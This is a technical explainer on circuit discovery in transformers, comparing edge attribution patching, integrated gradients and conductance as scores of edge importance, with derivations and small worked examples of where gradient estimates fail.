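# Integrated gradients and conductance as scores of edge importance in transformer circuits

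## What is an edge in a transformer circuit, and how is its importance measured?

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. It looks for the small part of a language model responsible for its behaviour on a narrow task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. This part, called a circuit, is a set of components and the connections, or edges, between them. Each edge carries the output of one component into the input of a later one. If a few hundred edges reproduce the behaviour, a researcher can study those instead of the whole model.

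The direct way to learn whether an edge matters is to interfere with it and watch the output, but models have so many edges that testing them all takes a lot of compute. Testing an edge on each prompt requires a forward pass, one complete run of the model from prompt to prediction. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model, so testing them all on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. The paper reports these tests for GPT-2 small but omits them for two larger models because they needed too much compute. CodeLlama-13B, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues analysed with another method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, has 3.88 million edges.

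Gradient-based methods, such as gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and conductance, estimate the importance of all edges together, using a number of passes that does not grow with the number of edges. To compare these methods, we need to define an edge and the quantity they estimate.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer turns each token of a prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, its embedding, and then processes these vectors layer by layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. No component overwrites the work of earlier ones. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so the input of a component is the embedding plus the outputs of everything before it. Bhaskar and colleagues write this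 for whole layers as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1))

where y_0 is the embedding, f_i the function that layer i computes, and y_i its output. The same holds for single heads, except that heads in one layer run in parallel and do not feed each other. GPT-2 also rescales the sum before using it (layer normalisation). One can count the rescaling as part of f_i, which leaves the sum itself exact.

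An edge is one term of that sum. The edge from j to i adds y_j to the input of i, however many layers lie between them. The software keeps only the running total, but Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that drawing edges between non-adjacent layers is justified because the stream is additive.

The total of 32,491 edges counts a head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Each input to a head in layer l, counting from zero, has 13l + 1 possible senders, which are the 13 components in each earlier layer and the embedding. Over all heads and their three inputs, this gives 31,320 edges. The MLPs add 1,014, and the final output, where the model converts the stream into a raw score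 (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, adds 157.

A transformer can also be divided into components in other ways. *What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) treats all the attention in a layer as one component, which would give GPT-2 small 325 edges. A finer graph might separate individual neurons or token positions. In the usual graph, an edge joins two components at the same position, and information moves between positions only inside the attention heads. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds edges for these steps inside the heads.

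Edges carry information that a list of important components lacks. Suppose an early head and a later head both affect the output. The early head may act through the later one, or it may write to the output directly while the later head only adjusts the strength of the signal. Tampering with a single edge distinguishes these cases, whereas tampering with a whole component gives the same result in both.

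### Patching an edge

To test an edge for a particular behaviour, researchers use a matched pair of prompts. For subject–verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A metric, M, measures the behaviour as a single number. For this pair, M is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". For the whole task, it is the total probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the total probability of verbs that don't. Across the 2,000 sentences that Hanna and colleagues used, M averages 0.16 for GPT-2 small on the clean inputs and −0.16 on the corrupted ones. For tasks with a single right answer, they use a difference in logits instead, because components that lower the metric can be hard to detect from probabilities.

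The choice of corrupted input determines what the test measures. Both prompts above call for a verb, so edges that help the model predict a verb do much the same on each, and swapping one activation for the other changes little. The test therefore picks out edges that handle grammatical number. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives another example. In indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is narrower than producing the right name. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) regards this dependence on prompt design as a weakness of the whole approach and proposes a method that needs no corrupted prompts, unlike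 the three scores compared here.

In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the corrupted input from the pair and stores every component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the clean input, but replaces the sender's term in the sum at one receiving component's input with the sender's stored corrupted output. All other components still get the sender's ordinary output. The receiver computes its output from the altered input, and the rest of the run continues from there.

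The patching effect is defined here as the clean value of the metric M minus its patched value. If patching an edge lowers M from 0.16 to 0.10, the effect is 0.06, and the edge supports the behaviour. A negative effect means that the edge works against the behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the absolute value of this effect. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, patches in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

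The activation is replaced with its corrupted value rather than zero because the model at least produces that value on a real sentence. The component may never produce an all-zero vector, and using one can disrupt the model even when the edge has no part in the task.

Before gradient methods, Conmy and colleagues automated edge patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output and discards each edge whose removal makes too little difference. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. However, ACDC still tests edges one at a time.

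### One gradient for many edges

A gradient describes how M responds to a very small change in an activation. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for a whole model in a single backward pass. It does not normally list a gradient for each edge, and doing so is unnecessary.

Call the vector on an edge a, and the full input of the receiving component r. Since r is a sum,

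r = a + (the terms from all other senders)

and a small change in a produces exactly the same change in r. The edge can influence M only through r. So the gradient of M with respect to a equals the gradient of M with respect to r, which is the step Syed and colleagues use to show that one backward pass is enough. All edges into the same receiving point share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 445 receiving points (432 head inputs, 12 MLPs and the final output), and their 445 gradient vectors, at each token position, serve all 32,491 edges.

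Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the residual stream, made just before the receiving component, that goes only to that component while the original goes to everything else. The relevant gradient is with respect to the copy, because the gradient with respect to the original would mix in the effects of all the other later components.

Edges into the same receiving point, such as the query input of one head, share a gradient, so their scores can differ only because their senders' outputs differ. This sharing reduces the compute needed for gradient scores. Edge attribution patching, the simplest gradient method, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Its scores can be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas patching moves the activation all the way from its clean value to its corrupted value.

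### From scores to a circuit

A circuit should cover a task rather than one sentence, so researchers score every edge on many pairs and average the results. An edge that helps on some sentences and hurts on others may average close to zero. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed integrated-gradients scores on ten samples of the indirect-object data and found that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges, excluding those with negligible averages, had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others.

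The usual procedure then ranks edges by the absolute value of the average. Ranking by the signed score would favour edges that raise the metric and drop those that lower it, which could produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. In indirect object identification, several heads in GPT-2 small lower the metric, and Hanna and colleagues keep them because they are part of what the model does.

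Taking the n edges with the largest absolute scores is the obvious next step, but it tends to leave loose ends, such as a head with strong inputs whose output goes nowhere in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues instead select greedily, starting at the output:

1. Begin with a circuit that contains only the final output.
2. Look at all unused edges whose receiving component is already in the circuit.
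3. Add the one with the largest absolute score, and add its sender if the circuit lacks it.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

The procedure can add an edge only after the edge's receiver is in the circuit, even if the edge has a very high score. Every component it adds has a path to the output, but some may have no incoming edges in the circuit. A final step prunes these components, then anything left unconnected by their removal, so the final circuit can have somewhat fewer edges than the target. In one run on subject–verb agreement with integrated-gradients scores, the target was 1,000 edges and the final circuit had 916.

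### Faithfulness

The test of the finished circuit uses patching again, this time on every edge outside the circuit at once. The model runs on the clean input, and all the excluded edges carry their corrupted values. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their senders compute during this run, which may differ from the ordinary clean value if a sender has itself received some corrupted input. Write M_C(x1) for the metric in this run, with x1 for the clean input and x0 for the corrupted one. Faithfulness is

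Φ = [M_C(x1) − M(x0)] / [M(x1) − M(x0)]

The denominator is the full change in the metric between the two inputs, and the numerator is the part of it that survives in the circuit. An empty circuit has a faithfulness of 0, the whole model a faithfulness of 1. Unfaithfulness is the distance from 1:

U = |1 − Φ|

For subject–verb agreement, the averages give a denominator of 0.16 − (−0.16) = 0.32. A circuit that reaches 0.12 on the clean input has Φ = 0.28 / 0.32 = 0.875 and U = 0.125. A circuit that reaches 0.20, perhaps because it lacks some edges that lower the full model's value, has Φ = 1.125 and the same U, because U measures the distance from Φ = 1 in either direction.

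The ratio becomes erratic when the denominator is small. Both circuits above differ from the model's metric by 0.04; on a sentence where the model's metric changes by only 0.01, the same difference gives U = 4. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports one sentence whose unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to about 80 as the circuit grew, and attributes most such extremes to near-zero denominators. Faithfulness also depends on how many edges the circuit may contain, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compare methods by areas calculated from the resulting curve.

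The patching effect of a single edge does not always predict the result of this test. Suppose two heads both pass on whether the subject is singular or plural, and either is sufficient for the behaviour. Patching the edge from one head changes nothing because the other head still supplies the information. Both edges therefore have an effect of zero, and a circuit built from these effects may omit both, even though patching them together destroys the behaviour. Choosing edges by their individual effects does not guarantee the most faithful circuit, even when every effect is known exactly.

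The interactions just described may explain a result from Nikankin and colleagues. They replaced greedy selection with integer linear programming, an optimisation method that looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, the total score rose substantially, but faithfulness did not rise as much. They suspect that the scores misstate the true importance of edges. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

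### Notation for the scores

The three scores draw on a path from the corrupted input x0 to the clean input x1. A number α marks the position on it, from 0 at the corrupted end to 1 at the clean end:

x(α) = x0 + α(x1 − x0)

The blending applies to token embeddings, since no sentence lies halfway between "The key" and "The keys". When the model runs on x(α), a(α) is the activation on a given edge, and g(α) is the gradient of M with respect to that activation. Both are vectors, and their product is the dot product, so every edge receives a single number. The total change in activation along the path is a(1) − a(0), which is the clean activation minus the corrupted one.

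Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and conductance all multiply values of g by changes in a. They differ in where along the path they take the gradient and in how much of the activation change they multiply it by.

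## What does multiplying the gradient by the change in activation measure?

Gradient-times-input estimates the effect of patching an edge without patching it. The score is the gradient of M on that edge times the difference between the edge's clean and corrupted activations. The estimate is exact if M changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other, and less accurate the more M curves.

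### The Taylor estimate

Take the clean run and let a single edge vary. Write m(a) for the value of the metric when that edge carries the activation a and the rest of the model runs as usual. With the edge's ordinary activation, m(a(1)) is simply M(x1). Patching replaces a(1) with a(0), so

patching effect = m(a(1)) − m(a(0))

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by the straight line that touches it there. At the clean activation, this gives

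m(a(0)) ≈ m(a(1)) + g(1) · (a(0) − a(1))

and therefore

patching effect ≈ g(1) · (a(1) − a(0))

The right-hand side is gradient-times-input. Syed and colleagues subtract in the other order, which only flips the sign.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, (3, 1) on the clean input and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, and the clean gradient is (0.05, 0.02). The change, clean minus corrupted, is (2, −1), so the score is 2 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.08. If the true patching effect is 0.06, the score overestimates it by 0.02.

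Neither factor alone measures an edge's importance. M may be very sensitive to an edge that carries the same vector on both prompts, but patching that edge changes nothing, so the product correctly gives it a score of zero. The score is also zero for an edge that carries very different vectors on the two prompts but has no influence on M.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out the error of this estimate. Write δ for the activation change a(1) − a(0) and H for the matrix of second derivatives of m at the clean activation. In the sign convention used here,

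patching effect = g(1) · δ − ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where the remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ. Halving the activation change halves the score but cuts the leading error to a quarter, so the estimate suits small changes. Nanda gives this as a reason to expect it to work for edges, since one edge is usually a small part of what its receiver takes in.

### From input attribution to edges

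The formula is older than circuit discovery. Researchers in input attribution study which parts of an input a prediction depends on. They score a token by multiplying the gradient with respect to its embedding by the difference between that embedding and a baseline. Hanna and colleagues trace this method to 2017 work by Shrikumar and others and call the edge formula essentially identical to it.

Nanda, in a project that began at the AI company Anthropic, applied the same product to activations inside a language model and named it attribution patching. The write-up already contains a version for edges, which combines the change in the sender's output with the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed and colleagues built a circuit-discovery method, edge attribution patching (EAP), on that version. For each pair of prompts, the procedure is:

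1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean input, store the outputs again and compute M.
3. Backpropagate from M through the clean run and store the gradient at every receiving point.
4. For each edge, subtract the sender's corrupted output from its clean output and take the dot product with the receiver's gradient.

Only the first three steps run the model. The fourth is a matrix multiplication. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving points, so the multiplication produces a table of 69,865 products. The table contains all 32,491 edge scores, and its other entries pair a sender with a receiving point that it cannot feed. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. Patching every edge separately takes roughly 8,000 times as much compute.

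### The choice of endpoint

EAP makes a Taylor estimate of the effect of patching corrupted activations into the clean run, so it uses g(1), the gradient on the clean input. Nanda instead patches clean activations into the corrupted run, and so uses g(0), the gradient on the corrupted input. The product g(0) · (a(1) − a(0)) is the Taylor estimate of how much M would rise.

The clean-end and corrupted-end scores can disagree completely, even without flat regions. Let M be the product of two activations, a and b, which both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a in the clean run lowers M from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to a is b, so the clean-end score is 1, which matches this effect. The corrupted-end score is 0, which is correct for the reverse experiment, since restoring a alone does nothing while b is still 0. But it is useless as an estimate of the effect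 of patching a in the clean run, because g(0), the gradient at the corrupted end, is computed with everything else corrupted too.

Wu and colleagues take the gradient in gradient-times-input at the corrupted input, but they want scores to track the effect of patching in the clean run. The baseline in their derivation is therefore a different score from EAP, and an argument about the errors of one does not necessarily apply to the other.

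### Saturation and overshoot

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), which introduced conductance, gives two small examples of how the gradient at one point can be a very poor guide to the effect of a large change. In the first, the input is x, y = 2x and z = min(y, 1), so z rises with y until y reaches 1 and then stays flat. (The paper prints "max", but the example needs a function that levels off at 1.) As x goes from 0 to 1, y goes from 0 to 2 and z goes from 0 to 1, so the true change in z is 1.

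The actual effect on z is 1. At the clean end, y = 2 lies on the flat part, so the gradient of z with respect to y is 0 and the score is 0 × 2 = 0. At the corrupted end, the gradient is 1 and the score is 1 × 2 = 2, which is double the actual effect.

The flat region is an example of saturation. If a researcher uses the scores to decide what to examine next, as Nanda recommends, a mistaken score of zero is worse than an inflated score. Patching the top candidates will reveal an inflated score, but the researcher won't check an edge at the bottom of the ranking.

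In the second example, the flat region comes first. The output is max(y − 1, 0), and y goes from 0 to 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The output stays at 0 until y passes 1, then rises to ε. The gradient at the clean end is 1, and multiplying it by the whole change in y gives 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the score is 1.1, eleven times the actual change in output of 0.1. (The paper prints the endpoint as 1 − ε, but the gradient there is zero, so the score would not overestimate the change.) Using the gradient at the corrupted end instead gives a score of 0, which misses the change.

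The gradient for an edge can also be close to zero at both the clean and corrupted activations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, measured the gradient for one edge of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit along a path between the two. It was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, and the metric responded only in between. Their formula for EAP takes the gradient at the corrupted activation, while their text describes it at the clean one, but either choice gives this edge a score near zero. They tested a single edge with five steps, so the result shows that the problem occurs in a real model but not how common it is. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over the path, as integrated gradients does.

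Syed and colleagues found overshoot in a small attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings. They moved one edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose fastest near the clean value but ended only slightly higher than it began, so the gradient at the clean value predicted a much larger increase than occurred. The other failures they plotted all involved edges from the embeddings. They attribute these failures to the model receiving a weighted average of two embeddings, which is an abnormal input for it.

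### Which parts of a transformer saturate

Nanda lists five sources of non-linearity in a transformer: the attention softmax, the MLP neurons, the multiplication of attention weights by values, layer normalisation, and the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities. Three of them have obvious flat regions. An attention weight hardly changes when it is near 0 or 1. An MLP neuron's input can be so negative that its output stays near zero whatever the edge carries. The model can give a token a probability so close to 1 that its log probability hardly changes. A metric based on logits avoids the last flat region because it skips the final softmax.

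The attention softmax affects the most edges. In GPT-2 small, 20,880 of the 32,491 edges end at a query or a key, and these influence the output only by changing attention weights. For each position in the text, the head computes a raw value from the query and key, and the softmax converts these values into positive weights that sum to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient that survives this step. Write w_j for the weight on position j and u_j for the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the raw value at position j is then

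w_j × Σ_(k≠j) w_k (u_j − u_k)

This is small when w_j is near 0. It is also small when w_j is near 1, because the other weights must then be near 0.

Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and M is the weight on the first. This weight is 0.99 on the clean input and 0.01 on the corrupted one, so M changes by 0.98. If only the raw value at the first position changes, it has to change by about 9.2 to move the weight this far. The gradient is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 on both inputs, compared with 0.25 when the weights are equal. Multiplying the gradient on either input by the change in the raw value gives a score of about 0.09, less than a tenth of the true effect. Gradient-times-input therefore undervalues the query and key edges of heads that switch decisively from one word to another, and these heads are likely to matter for the task.

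The formula also gives a small result in a third case, when the attended positions have the same effect on the output and every difference u_j − u_k vanishes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing one of the first two raw values moves the weight to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient and the effect of patching that one raw value are both zero, so the Taylor estimate is correct. The limitation is in testing one raw value at a time, as with two redundant heads. Their method, GIM, modifies backpropagation to approximate the effect of disturbing several raw values together, so its scores no longer estimate the effect of single-edge patching.

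Multiplying the clean-input gradient by the change in activation overestimates the effect when one activation feeds both factors of a product. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 that a head multiplies by 4 to get its query and by 5 to get its key. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting the input to zero reduces it to 0, so the true change is 180. The gradient at the clean input is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives a score of 360, twice the true change. At the corrupted input, the query and key are both zero, so the gradient and the score are also zero. An edge directly into the query doesn't have this problem, because the key stays fixed. The doubling can affect edges further upstream that influence both the query and the key of the same later head.

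Layer normalisation divides a vector by its size, so its gradient is zero in the direction of that vector. According to Nanda, this makes the estimate very inaccurate for patches of the whole residual stream but should matter little for small patches, because a single component's contribution is usually almost perpendicular to the total in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

The receiving component alone is not enough to predict which scores will be wrong. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of individual MLP neurons' activation functions with the curvature of the metric through the rest of the network. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the neuron's curvature to correct the estimate raised the error to more than 750%.

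### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

The failures so far depend on the edge, but one popular metric makes EAP fail on all edges at once. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the clean model's next-token probabilities and q for those of the patched model, it is

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Conmy and colleagues recommended it for patching because it applies to any task, with no need to specify right and wrong answers.

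EAP computes its gradient in the clean run, where q equals p. The divergence is at its minimum there, and the gradient of a smooth function at its minimum is zero, so every edge gets a score of zero, however much patching it would change the output. Actual patching avoids this problem because it measures the divergence after the activation has changed. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

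Wu and colleagues ran into a separate numerical problem with Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, rounding turned some token probabilities into exact zeros, which made the KL divergence infinite. Their main results report only logit and probability differences, though the KL experiments they could run led to the same conclusions.

The zero gradient is specific to the clean endpoint. On a blend of the clean and corrupted embeddings, the model's output generally differs from its clean output, so the gradient of the KL divergence is generally nonzero. Hanna and colleagues could therefore use KL divergence once they took gradients at such blends.

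## How does integrated gradients score an edge?

Integrated gradients scores an edge by multiplying its change in activation by the average gradient along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Gradient-times-input uses the same change in activation but takes the gradient at only one end of the path. Researchers first used integrated gradients to score a network's inputs, whose scores provably add up to the total change in the output. That proof does not apply to most edges inside a transformer.

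### The original method for inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, set out to divide a network's prediction among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Their method compares the input with a baseline that carries no information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings made entirely of zeros. Write x0 for the baseline, x1 for the input and M for the network's output. The method moves from x0 to x1 in a straight line and gives the i-th entry of the input the score

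IG_i = (x1 − x0)_i × ∫ (∂M/∂x_i) dα

with α running from 0 to 1 and the gradient evaluated at x(α). Since α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is simply the average gradient over the path.

The scores add up to M(x1) − M(x0), a property called completeness. The proof is short. On a straight path, the i-th entry moves at the constant rate (x1 − x0)_i, so by the chain rule

dM/dα = Σ_i (∂M/∂x_i) × (x1 − x0)_i

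We then integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes M(x1) − M(x0) by the fundamental theorem for line integrals. On the right, each (x1 − x0)_i is constant and can move outside its integral, which leaves the sum of the scores. The result still holds if M has kinks, such as those a ReLU produces, unless the path runs along one.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Because of completeness, the scores should add up to the actual change in M. If they don't, the sum needs more points.

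When inputs interact, scores that satisfy completeness can't always match every input's patching effect. Take the earlier example of a product, now with two inputs that both go from 0 to 1. Each gradient averages ½ over the path, so each input scores ½ and the scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. But each input has a patching effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2, and no complete set of scores can match both.

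The split can also be very uneven. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of M = min(x, y), with x going from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 3. Along the straight line, x is always smaller, so x scores 1 and y scores 0, although resetting either one would bring M down to 0. Shapley–Shubik, an older method from economics, switches the inputs one at a time and averages over all possible orders, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

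### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a faulty score from a network that behaves strangely. Besides completeness, they list five properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one entry and the outputs differ, that entry gets a nonzero score. Gradient-times-input fails this in flat regions.
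- Dummy: an entry that M does not depend on gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sums of their scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however they are built.
- Symmetry: if swapping two entries never changes M, and the entries have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

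The paper also claimed that integrated gradients is almost the only method with these properties. Path methods integrate gradients along any path from the baseline to the input. According to the paper, only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and among single paths only the straight line satisfies symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. The claim relies on a theorem by Friedman about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative scores also allows paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

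A path with a loop shows the problem. Let M = xy again, and go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The path moves left along the top of the square, where the gradient with respect to x is 1, and right along the bottom, where it is 0. So x scores −1 and y scores 2. The total is still 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms in the claim. But M never falls when x rises on this square, and no path that moves steadily towards the input, or average of such paths, could give x a negative score.

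To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no entry get a negative score if M never decreases as the entries move from baseline to input. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. Another theorem extends the result, under some conditions, to networks with ReLU and max functions.

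The repaired theorem still allows many paths besides the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Researchers also use other paths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists adaptive paths, paths through progressively blurred images and paths defined by a generative model.

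These results are all about scoring inputs, so they give no reason to prefer integrated gradients for the edges of a transformer, where the activation being scored is not the quantity that moves along the chosen path.

### From inputs to edges

Hanna and colleagues applied the method to circuit discovery as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The baseline is now the corrupted prompt, and the path is the blend of token embeddings x(α) defined earlier. In "The key on the cabinet" and "The keys on the cabinet", only the second token differs, so only its embedding changes along the path. The prompts must have the same number of tokens because the method blends embeddings position by position.

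With K points on the path, an edge's score is

EAP-IG = [a(1) − a(0)] · (1/K) Σ g(k/K), for k = 1, …, K

Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss equal to −M and with corrupted minus clean activations. The two changes of sign cancel, so the score is the same. For each pair of prompts, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both inputs and store every component's output, as in EAP, along with the token embeddings.
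2. For each k from 1 to K, blend the embeddings, with weight k/K on the clean ones and the rest on the corrupted ones. Run the model on the blend and compute M.
3. After each of these runs, backpropagate from M and add the gradient at every receiving point to a running total.
4. Divide each total by K.
5. Score each edge as in EAP, but with the receiver's average gradient in place of its clean-input gradient.

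The blended runs supply only gradients. The change in activation comes from the two ordinary runs, so the score doesn't account for how the activation changes in between.

The last blend is the clean input, so its run can also serve as the clean run in step 1. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the procedure is equivalent to 1 + 3K forward passes. That is 16 for K = 5, compared with 4 for EAP. Even K = 200 requires only 601, less than a fiftieth of the number needed to patch GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges one by one.

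Every blend except the last is an abnormal input of the kind that Syed and colleagues blamed for some of EAP's failures. Some of the gradients may therefore reflect behaviour that the model never shows on real sentences.

### What the average repairs

In the earlier saturation example, where the output levels off halfway along the path, the two endpoint gradients gave scores of 0 and 2. The gradient averages ½ over the whole path, and multiplying that by the activation's change of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

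Integrated gradients also gives the correct score in the overshoot example, where the output rises only over the last eleventh of the path. The average gradient is 1/11, and multiplying it by the activation's change of 1.1 gives 0.1, the true change in the output.

The same holds for an attention head that switches decisively between two positions. If the raw attention score moves in a straight line, the exact integral gives 0.98, the full change in the attention weight, while the gradient at either end gave about 0.09.

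In all three examples, the activation changes at a constant rate and is the only route to the output. Neither condition usually holds inside a transformer.

### Why completeness fails inside the model

EAP-IG moves the token embeddings along a straight line at a constant rate. The activation on a hidden edge is the output of an attention head or an MLP, often many non-linear layers later, so it can change speed, curve or turn back as the embeddings move.

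Suppose the hidden activation is a = x² and M = a², so both go from 0 to 1 as x does. The gradient of M with respect to a is 2a = 2x², which averages ⅔ over the path, so the score is ⅔ × 1 = ⅔. All of the change in M passes through a, so a complete score would be 1. Patching a also changes M by 1. The score is too low because a changes slowly at first, when the gradient is small, and fastest at the end, when the gradient is large. Averaging over equal steps in x therefore gives too much weight to the early gradients.

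The completeness proof moves a constant rate of change outside the integral, and this step fails for a hidden activation whose rate of change varies along the path. The chain rule multiplies each gradient by the activation's rate of change at that point on the path, so a varying rate has to stay inside the integral. Integrated gradients instead multiplies the integral of the gradients by the activation's total change.

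The proof still works for the 445 edges in GPT-2 small that start at the embeddings, one for each receiving point. These edges all carry the same vector, which does move in a straight line, and their gradients add up to the full gradient of M with respect to the embeddings. Their scores therefore sum to M(x1) − M(x0) if the integral is exact. This is not guaranteed for the other 32,046 edges.

This affects the test for whether K is large enough. The test works for the embedding edges, where a wrong total means that the path needs more points. For a deeper set of edges, more points may not correct a wrong total, because even the exact integral may not give the right one.

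The name EAP-IG has been used for methods that integrate along different paths. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes EAP-IG as integrating gradients between clean and corrupted activations, and its formula takes gradients at interpolated activations. Hanna and colleagues gave the name to a different method, although variants that interpolate activations do exist.

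### The average gradient on its own

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) averaged gradients at hidden units in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, before circuit researchers took up integrated gradients. They define a unit's influence as the gradient of the output with respect to that unit, averaged over any distribution of inputs the researcher chooses. The distribution could be all images of one class, a single image (in which case the influence is just the gradient), or evenly weighted points on a line from a baseline to an input.

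Dhamdhere and colleagues call this last version internal influence. It is the average of g(α), so the EAP-IG score is internal influence times the change in activation.

Without the extra factor, the score can have the wrong sign, which is one of Dhamdhere and colleagues' objections to internal influence. In their example, the hidden unit is y = −x and the output equals y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the gradient with respect to y is +1 throughout, so internal influence is +1. Multiplying by the change in y, which is −1, gives the correct score of −1. The factor also makes the score zero for edges that carry the same vector on both prompts, as in gradient-times-input.

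Their other objection, that internal influence lacks completeness, still applies to EAP-IG at hidden edges. But their experiments compare conductance with the average gradient alone, so a poor result for internal influence there is not evidence against EAP-IG.

### How many steps the path needs

When scoring inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation model. EAP-IG usually uses only five steps, a choice that comes from a test by Hanna and colleagues on GPT-2 small.

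Hanna and colleagues built circuits with step counts from 2 to 50 on three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a later year, and predicting a gendered pronoun after a profession. Using one step is equivalent to EAP, because the only point on the path is the clean input. With two steps, the circuits for the year task were unfaithful. Every count above two gave similarly high faithfulness on all three tasks, and they chose five to leave a margin for error.

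They offer two possible reasons why so few steps are enough. The activations for a clean and a corrupted prompt are probably much closer together than those for a photograph and a black image, so the path is shorter. An accurate approximation of the integral may also be unnecessary, because EAP-IG finds faithful circuits even though its scores estimate the patching effects poorly. The test measured the faithfulness of circuits, so it cannot show whether the individual scores had converged by five steps.

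The three small examples show how much the scores can still change. The table gives the score for different numbers of steps and for an average of only the two endpoint gradients.

| Where the gradient is near zero | True change | K = 1 (EAP) | K = 3 | K = 5 | Both endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the path | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All but the last eleventh | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
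| Both ends (attention weight) | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

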